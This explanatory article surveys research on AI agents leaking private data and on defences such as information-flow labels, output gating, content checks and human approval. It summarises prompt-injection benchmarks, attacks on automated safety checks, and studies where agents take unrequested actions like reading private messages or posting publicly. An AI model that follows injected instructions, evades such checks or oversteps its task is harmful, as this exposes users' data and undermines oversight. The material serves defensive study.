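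The main test covered three channels in 4,979 runs, with one agent delegating work to another. The researchers checked tool arguments in a smaller sample of 100 scenarios per model.

| Channel | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Final reply | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |
| Any of the three above | 68.9% |
| Arguments sent to tools (smaller sample) | 62–86%, depending on the model |

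In 41.7 percent of all runs, the final reply contained no leak but another channel did. An audit of replies alone would therefore have missed about 60 percent of the runs with a leak in any of the three main channels. In a separate test, a filter on the final reply cut leaks in replies from 48 to 1 percent but left those in internal channels at 31 percent.

Most of these internal leaks may not be information releases, because a company that can restore both agents has both inside its rollback boundary. El Yagoubi and colleagues still count them because their study tests data minimisation, the principle that even trusted parts of a system should get only the data they need. Tool arguments matter more for release to outsiders, since they can go to other companies' services.

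The exact rates are also uncertain. In the main test, messages between agents leaked in 69.3 percent of runs without an attack. In a smaller test of four agent frameworks, also without attacks, the rate was only 28 to 35 percent. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the gap to attacks in the main test, but attacks can't explain it because the 69.3 percent figure comes from runs without them. The choice of scenarios may explain the gap. All five models were from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

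Huang and colleagues distinguish the private items a system uses internally from those that an attacker can recover from its output. They sent 30 attack queries to each of several small test systems and repeated the experiment five times with each of five models. Agents that drew on stored memories revealed every memory they had used, in every trial. Systems that answered from retrieved documents revealed at least one private item in 80 to 98 percent of trials, but all the items in at most 21 percent. When the private items were tool arguments, 27 to 100 percent of trials had a leak, depending on the model.

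When Huang and colleagues used ordinary prompts instead of attacks, tool arguments leaked private data in at most 2.7 percent of trials, far below AgentLeak's 62 to 86 percent. AgentLeak counts any disclosure, even a paraphrase, of some two dozen fields that the task did not require, while Huang and colleagues count only exact matches with items from a store of five. When they checked 200 outputs by hand, they found that exact matching had missed 12 of the 100 that leaked. That is too few to explain the gap, so the difference in the data the agents handled probably matters more, and a leakage rate is hard to interpret without a list of what counted as private.

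A leak can also cross several parts of a system. *Agents That Know Too Much*, a June 2026 survey, gives the example of an agent that reads a value from a database, saves it to memory and later forwards it to another agent. The survey found no benchmark that followed data through all these places under a stated privacy policy. PrivacyBench, released in October, follows one user's agent across several tasks and tools but does not include communication between agents.

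### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control tries to block leaks before they happen, rather than find them afterward as a benchmark does, by labeling data and checking the labels before each tool call. Costa and colleagues' system for agents, FIDES, can label data with the people allowed to read it. When the agent combines data, only people on every source's list may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read a budget, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read a contract, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. Before the agent emails the summary, ordinary code checks the recipients against that list and blocks the call if any of them isn't on it. A second label records whether data came from a trusted source, so that instructions hidden in a web page cannot trigger an email.

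FIDES also requires a list of the data each tool may read and a list of the data it may write. The write list resembles a modifies clause, except that each item has a label showing who can see it.

The simplest form of this system soon becomes unusable because everything the model writes inherits the labels of everything in its context. After reading one confidential record, the model can write to almost no one. FIDES therefore keeps confidential results in variables and puts only the variables' names in the model's context. The model can then use the mail tool to send a variable's contents without reading them. If the next step depends on the contents, a separate model with no access to tools can read them and answer in a fixed format. A yes or no carries at most one bit, so a declassification rule based on how much the agent releases might let it use that answer but block free text.

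Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that hide malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack. It also completed an average of 8 percent more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16 percent more when both used OpenAI's o1. These results concern attacks, so they don't show how well FIDES would stop an agent that overshares without being attacked.

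FIDES formally guarantees *explicit secrecy*, which is weaker than noninterference. It prevents secret data from flowing directly into something an outsider can see, but does not cover what the outsider can infer from the agent's choice of tool calls, or from timing and message size. The guarantee would permit the version of the doctor search that runs only for epilepsy, because the query contains nothing from the record. FIDES might still block that search if the model had read the diagnosis, because the query would inherit the diagnosis's label.

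Someone or something has to assign the labels, and a wrong label defeats the check, as Mohammadi and colleagues found with speculative calls. *SPA* (2026) adapts information-flow control to agents that persist from one request to the next. It explains that detailed rules for each tool can express conditions that simple labels cannot, but security then depends on someone having written every rule correctly and completely.

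*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) presents FlowSeal, which combines checks in code with a second language model. That model receives only the relevant protected records and the proposed output, and answers "SAFE" or "BLOCKED" without giving reasons, since the reasons might leak protected information. Unlike a word filter, it can recognise a paraphrase. The paper criticises FIDES, designed by Costa and colleagues, for leaving enforcement to the language model, but in FIDES ordinary code makes the final check.

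Staab and colleagues' own system, PrivacyFlow, starts without labels. Before acting, the agent plans what it will send and notes where each piece of information came from and why it was collected. It then works out what each recipient could infer by combining the message with what they already know. Depending on the result, the agent goes ahead, removes details, refuses or asks the user. The table shows how six models did on PrivacyBench with and without this planning.

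| Model | Sequences without a leak | With PrivacyFlow | Task score | With PrivacyFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.6% | 81.7% | 0.846 | 0.759 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.9% | 75.1% | 0.970 | 0.942 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.8% | 68.8% | 0.964 | 0.909 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% | 75.3% | 0.922 | 0.766 |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 58.8% | 0.892 | 0.780 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 14.6% | 69.8% | 0.902 | 0.716 |

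A simple instruction to protect the user's privacy had much less effect. In the three models that Staab and colleagues tested with it, the share of steps without a leak changed by at most 3.2 percentage points, and Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked more.

Task scores fell mostly for reasons other than withholding secrets. With PrivacyFlow, Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 240 steps that it had previously completed, and 201 of them involved no leak with or without the planning. Usually the plan had left out something the task needed, so better planning might recover much of the loss. The extra reasoning also made each sequence take about 3.9 times as long.

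Unlike FIDES, PrivacyFlow has no code that enforces the approved plan, so the agent can still depart from it. In a sample of 200 steps that leaked despite the planning, the most common error was choosing more revealing content than the task required, such as a full street address when the recipient only needed to confirm a ZIP code. The leak figures also depend on the judgments of a language model from the same family as the models that wrote the test data.

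Asking the user can settle cases that the agent can't. Counting user-approved releases as acceptable raises the share of Gemini 3.1 Pro's sequences without a leak from 68.8 to 80.3 percent, but Gemini asked in a quarter of its steps, and GPT-5.4 asked in 89 percent. The user in these tests was another language model, which accepted most of the plans it saw, so the results don't show how carefully a person would read that many requests.

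## Holding a message back until the task has been checked

Gating holds a message until its task has passed its checks. It stopped all 500 stray emails in the Atomix test by Mohammadi and colleagues. Gray's rule for cash machines worked the same way, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes, so the software has to hold a message before the later steps are known.

Suppose an agent books a trip. It reserves a flight and a hotel, emails the traveller a confirmation, and then tries to reserve a car. With a gate, the email goes through these steps:

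1. The agent calls the mail tool. The software running the agent stores the email in an outbox, a list of messages waiting to go out, and replies that the email is queued.
2. The agent continues with its remaining steps, including the car.
3. Once no calls are still running, the software seals the task, so the agent can add nothing more to it.
4. The software checks whether the task may commit.
5. If the task passes, the software sends the email. If it fails, the software deletes the email and cancels the reservations in reverse order.

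If no car is available, the trip falls through and the traveller never gets a confirmation. The airline and the hotel still see their reservations, because Atomix makes cancellable bookings immediately.

Ordinary business software often uses a simpler version, called a transactional outbox. A program changes the database and, in the same transaction, writes a message about the change to a table. A separate program sends the messages in that table. If the transaction aborts, the database discards both the change and the message.

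### Atomix's commit rule

When several agents work on the same records, a task can complete all its steps and still be out of date. Atomix therefore numbers pieces of work in order and lets a sealed task *T* commit only if

frontier(*r*) ≥ e(*T*) for every *r* in R(*T*).

R(*T*) is the set of resources that the task read or may change, such as a customer's order. e(*T*) is the highest number among those reads and changes. frontier(*r*) is a counter for resource *r*. The coordinating software raises it to a given number only after all work on *r* with a lower number has finished. A task may commit when no earlier work on any resource in R(*T*) can still arrive.

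Suppose task 7 is cancelling an order while task 8 has read the same order and written an email telling the customer that it ships tomorrow. Until task 7 finishes, the order's counter stands at 7, which is less than 8, so the email waits. When task 7 finishes, the counter rises to 8 and the rule allows task 8 to proceed. Atomix then compares the order with the version that task 8 read. Because the order has changed, Atomix restarts task 8 without sending the email.

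The rule works only if the software raises the counters correctly. When Mohammadi and colleagues raised a counter too early, tasks committed in the wrong sequence in all 200 trials. When they never raised it, all 200 tasks stayed blocked. An agent that hangs can therefore hold up other agents' messages about the same order until the software stops waiting for that agent.

Atomix's own processing takes about eight microseconds per step, so nearly all of the delay comes from waiting for the task. The commit rule covers only the order of events, so checking what a message contains takes a separate test, which an operator can add at the same point.

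### Cordon's check on where a message came from

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds such a test into the gate. In its main example, which closely resembles the outage example, an agent reads logs that contain an API key, summarises them, writes a note about the repair and prepares a message for a Slack channel. Each call is reasonable by itself, but together they can carry the key from the logs to the channel.

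Cordon, published in June 2026, makes local changes in *shadow state*, a version of the files visible only to the task. The agent reads its own edits there, while everyone else still sees the old files. Messages and other external actions go to an outbox. Cordon also keeps a graph of which results came from which. In this example, one arrow leads from the log to the summary and another from the summary to the Slack message.

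Before committing, Cordon looks for a path from any secret to a recipient not allowed to have it. The summary counts as derived from a secret even if it no longer contains the text of the key. This catches a key that the agent has encoded or split up, which a filter searching for the original text would miss. The check may also block a harmless summary that left the key out. FIDES, the system of labels by Costa and colleagues, tracks data in a similar way but checks each call before it runs, whereas Cordon can check a task's messages and file changes together.

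Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks that each led an agent into a harmful action. Without protection, the agent carried out the action in all 45. Cordon stopped every one, while versions of existing defences, such as sandboxes and output filters, stopped 14 beforehand, detected five only afterwards and missed 26.

The researchers built these tasks around the kinds of harm that Cordon's rules describe. The perfect score is therefore good evidence that the rules work as designed, but weak evidence about harms that nobody wrote a rule for. The score of 14 probably understates what a careful company could do with existing tools, because each defence was tested alone. The 45 tasks combine nine types of defence with five types of harm, so each defence was tested on only five tasks. Only two of the five types of harm, or 18 tasks, involve sending secrets out, and the other 27 tasks involve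 changing or deleting files.

Cordon didn't noticeably interfere with ordinary work. The agent completed 90 percent of a set of τ-bench tasks with Cordon and 87.5 percent without it. It completed all of a set of command-line tasks in both cases. These results don't show how often Cordon would block a legitimate message that draws on confidential data, such as an email giving a patient her own test results.

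In the 45 risky tasks, approving every action that Cordon flagged raised the average time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, with one approval per task on average. The delay would be longer if the person approving the actions were not immediately available.

### Ordering, delaying and sending less

A company can get some of the benefit of a gate by putting the steps in the right order. Database researchers studying *flexible transactions*, which can try alternatives when a step fails, distinguished three kinds of step. A *compensatable* step has a compensating action. A *retriable* step will eventually succeed if the program keeps trying. A *pivot* is neither compensatable nor retriable, and each transaction may have at most one. DevPath's *Long-Lived Transactions and Sagas*, a course for programmers, describes the pivot as the boundary between steps that can fail and steps that can't.

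To book a trip, the program might first reserve a hotel that it can cancel, then buy a nonrefundable flight, and email the traveller last. If the purchase fails, the program cancels the hotel and doesn't send the email. If the purchase succeeds, the program keeps trying until the email goes out. This needs no outbox, but somebody has to know the steps in advance. The scheme doesn't work for a trip with two nonrefundable flights, because the second purchase could fail after the first has gone through.

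A program can keep working while its output is held back. Nightingale, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2006) used this to speed up file storage in *Rethink the Sync*. A cautious program normally waits for each write to reach the disk. Their file system lets the program continue and delays only its external output, until the data behind that output is safely stored. They call this *external synchrony* because an outside observer can't distinguish the computer's output from that of one whose programs wait for every write. Like other solutions to the output commit problem, it protects only against crashes.

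The "undo send" delay in email programs holds a message briefly, with no check except the sender's own second thoughts. It helps a person who notices the wrong address just after clicking, but it helps an unattended agent much less. If an agent sends an email one minute into a five-minute task and the delay is 30 seconds, the email leaves with three and a half minutes of work still to do, and any of that work might show that the email was wrong.

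Software can also change a message instead of blocking or delaying it. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) proposes six responses besides allowing or denying an action: pause it, refer it to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the request, defer it until a condition holds, or roll it back. For the log summary, the software could modify the request by removing the key, or narrow the agent's permissions so that it can post only to channels without contractors. Tallam measured the speed and internal consistency of the part that makes these decisions, but did not test the design with live agents.

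Sending a link can also keep a release small. If the logs are on a page that requires a company login and the agent posts only a link to it, the contractors learn at first only that the page exists. The company can close the page when it notices the key, and anyone who hasn't opened the link by then learns nothing more.

### Asking a person before sending

AI companies offer several kinds of approval before an agent sends something. According to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, its agent, Work, asks the user before it creates, changes, sends, posts or deletes anything in a connected service, unless the user has approved that function in advance. Mistral tells users to check the recipients and content before they approve. Work has a stop button, but users should consider an action done once it has reached the outside service.

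OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists sending an email among the actions that may need extra review. Depending on the account and the app, ChatGPT may ask before every action, ask only before changes, approve low-risk actions automatically, or not ask at all. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* says that when a business builds its own agent, write actions require human approval by default, but the agent's builder can change this.

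Anthropic relies more on automated review. Its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a browser agent whose newer side panel checks each action by default and stops to ask only when needed. In every mode, Claude must get permission before it enters potentially sensitive information into a website, and it is never allowed to permanently delete an email. The guide does not list sending an email among the actions that always require permission or those that are prohibited, although Anthropic advises users to stay close when the work involves "messages sent as you".

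OpenAI and Mistral let users approve reading separately from writing, and Mistral describes read-only functions as usually safe to approve in advance. That is reasonable for looking up an issue in the project tracker of the user's own company, but less reasonable for a search whose query reveals information to another company.

People often approve requests without looking closely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who worked with a coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

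The check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked six that the check allowed. Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone. The testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own code and had little to lose. The commands were also dangerous in ways that a reviewer could see from the text. A person might do better, and a check worse, at catching a polite email addressed to the wrong customer.

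*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied everyday actions, including messages. 113 people who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day, in which seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model let routine actions through and referred the rest to the participant. A third group first wrote rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The table shows how often people who were asked approved three of the unrequested actions, and all seven combined.

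| Unrequested action | Asked about everything | Asked when a model referred it | Asked under their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who judged every action blocked about 60 percent of the unrequested ones, far more than Anthropic's testers did. The studies differ too much to compare directly, but Yan showed people only 18 requests, each plainly describing the action and any recipient, data or amount involved. Coding agents often show a command instead. The model in the second group referred all seven unrequested actions to a person, so a person approved every one that went ahead in that group.

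Writing rules in advance did not help, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved most of what they were asked about. The last column leaves out actions that a rule had already allowed or blocked, so part of the difference may come from which people saw each request.

Reports of real damage also point to poorly designed requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request did not show what the action would do. For example, a request to run a short script can look routine even though the script could contain any code. The paper attributes the automatic approvals to the hundreds of requests that users would otherwise have to answer in a session.

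*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests telling users in each request whether they could recover from the action. This could help with a file edit, but a calendar service might correctly mark cancelling a meeting with a supplier as recoverable even though the supplier will read the cancellation notice. The request would also need to show who will receive information as a result of the action.

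Metere argues that asking a person to approve every irreversible call turns approval into a formality. He proposes testing an agent's *skills*, packages of instructions and scripts for particular jobs, before use. The software then runs the calls that a tested skill declared in advance and asks a person only about the rest. This would reduce the number of requests, but a skill allowed to email customers could still email the wrong one.

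An outbox also lets an agent ask less often, because a person can review all of a task's messages together at the end. People seem to look harder at larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it shows them and 3 percent of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic. Users surely made some of those rejections because they preferred something else, not because they spotted a danger.

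### Messages that cannot wait

A message can't get a reply while it is held. Suppose an agent negotiating with a supplier offers $40 a unit, the supplier asks for $52, and the agent raises its offer to $44. If the gate held the first offer until the negotiation was over, the negotiation would never start. A support agent that needs to ask a customer which order she means has the same problem.

The company can treat each message as a separate task with its own check, which might block any offer above $50 or any mention of the limit. But once an offer is sent, the company can't take back what it revealed. If the company's budget falls to $42 the next day, the supplier still knows that the company was willing to pay $44.

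Releasing two held messages together is also impossible in general. Suppose a task ends with an email telling a customer that her refund is approved and a message asking the accounts department to pay it. Atomix sends held messages one at a time, so if the email goes out but the message to accounts keeps failing, the customer expects money that nobody has been told to pay. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no software above the tools can prevent this. Prevention would require both receivers to accept a message provisionally and then confirm or discard it on request, which ordinary mail servers don't do. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records what went out. The company can reduce the harm by sending the accounts message first, since an internal payment request is easier to withdraw than a promise to a customer.

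The "queued" reply can also mislead the agent. An agent that takes it to mean "delivered" might close the customer's support ticket or tell a manager that the customer has her answer. If the gate then discards the email, the customer hears nothing and her ticket is closed. Or the agent might look in the Sent folder, find nothing and write the email again, leaving two versions in the outbox. Atomix reports the task's final outcome, but the agent may have finished by then.

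A gate holds back a call only if the call passes through it and is labelled correctly. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately mislabelled effects in another test, 17 irreversible actions got through in 200 trials. Cordon rejects tools that can't describe their effects, or at least records that they crossed the boundary, but it could miss an incomplete description.

Checks on content make mistakes too. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, tried attacks designed to get past Anthropic's automated check. After Anthropic strengthened the check, it still missed 7 percent of them, down from 12 percent. An agent's accidental mistakes may be easier or harder to catch than these attacks. If two customers are called Sophia Silva, a check can't detect that an email is going to the wrong one unless it has information that the agent lacked or ignored.

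### What a delay tells the person waiting

Waiting can cost money, and it can also release information. Suppose a supplier asks whether a company will renew its contract and thinks the chances are even. From experience, the supplier expects an answer within a day 90 percent of the time if the company means to renew and 40 percent of the time if it doesn't. If the gate holds the answer for more than a day, the supplier sees a silence that has a 10 percent chance of occurring if the company will renew and a 60 percent chance if it won't. The supplier's estimate of the chance of renewal therefore falls from 50 percent to about 14 percent, and the supplier may start looking for other customers even if the company intends to renew.

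A short acknowledgement, such as "We will answer by Friday", can prevent this if the company sends it whatever the answer will be. If the gate releases most emails in seconds but holds those about legal disputes for review, a regular correspondent could also learn to recognise a dispute from the wait. Giving every email the same delay would hide the difference but slow down the emails that don't need review.

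### The outage example with a gate

A gate would treat the four calls in the outage example differently.

| Tool call | When it takes effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the configuration file | At once, with a saved copy | The server must use the new settings before anyone can see whether they work |
| Search for the error message | At once | The agent needs the results to choose its next step |
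| Post the log summary | After the check | The agent can finish the repair without it |
| Email the customer | After the check | The agent can finish the repair without it |

The engineer can reverse the early edit but not the early search, so any protection, such as removing the company's name and server addresses from the query, has to come before the search. Neither Atomix nor Cordon would normally hold the search, because Atomix doesn't treat a read as an effect that needs gating and Cordon runs read-only calls without putting them in its outbox.

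Cordon's graph would connect the log summary to the key, and the check could block the post or require a version without the key. But if the repair depends on the contractors, holding the post prolongs the outage. The agent could immediately send them a prewritten notice that the service is down and someone is working on it, and leave the logs for later.

The refund email needs a different check, one that compares its promise with the company's refund policy and with what the agent has authority to offer. The email contains no secret, and a gate that checked only whether the task had succeeded would release it as soon as the service was running again.

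If the engineer steps in before the task commits, restoring the old settings and emptying the outbox undoes everything except the search and the notice. If the messages have already gone out, the company still has to replace the key and write to the customer.
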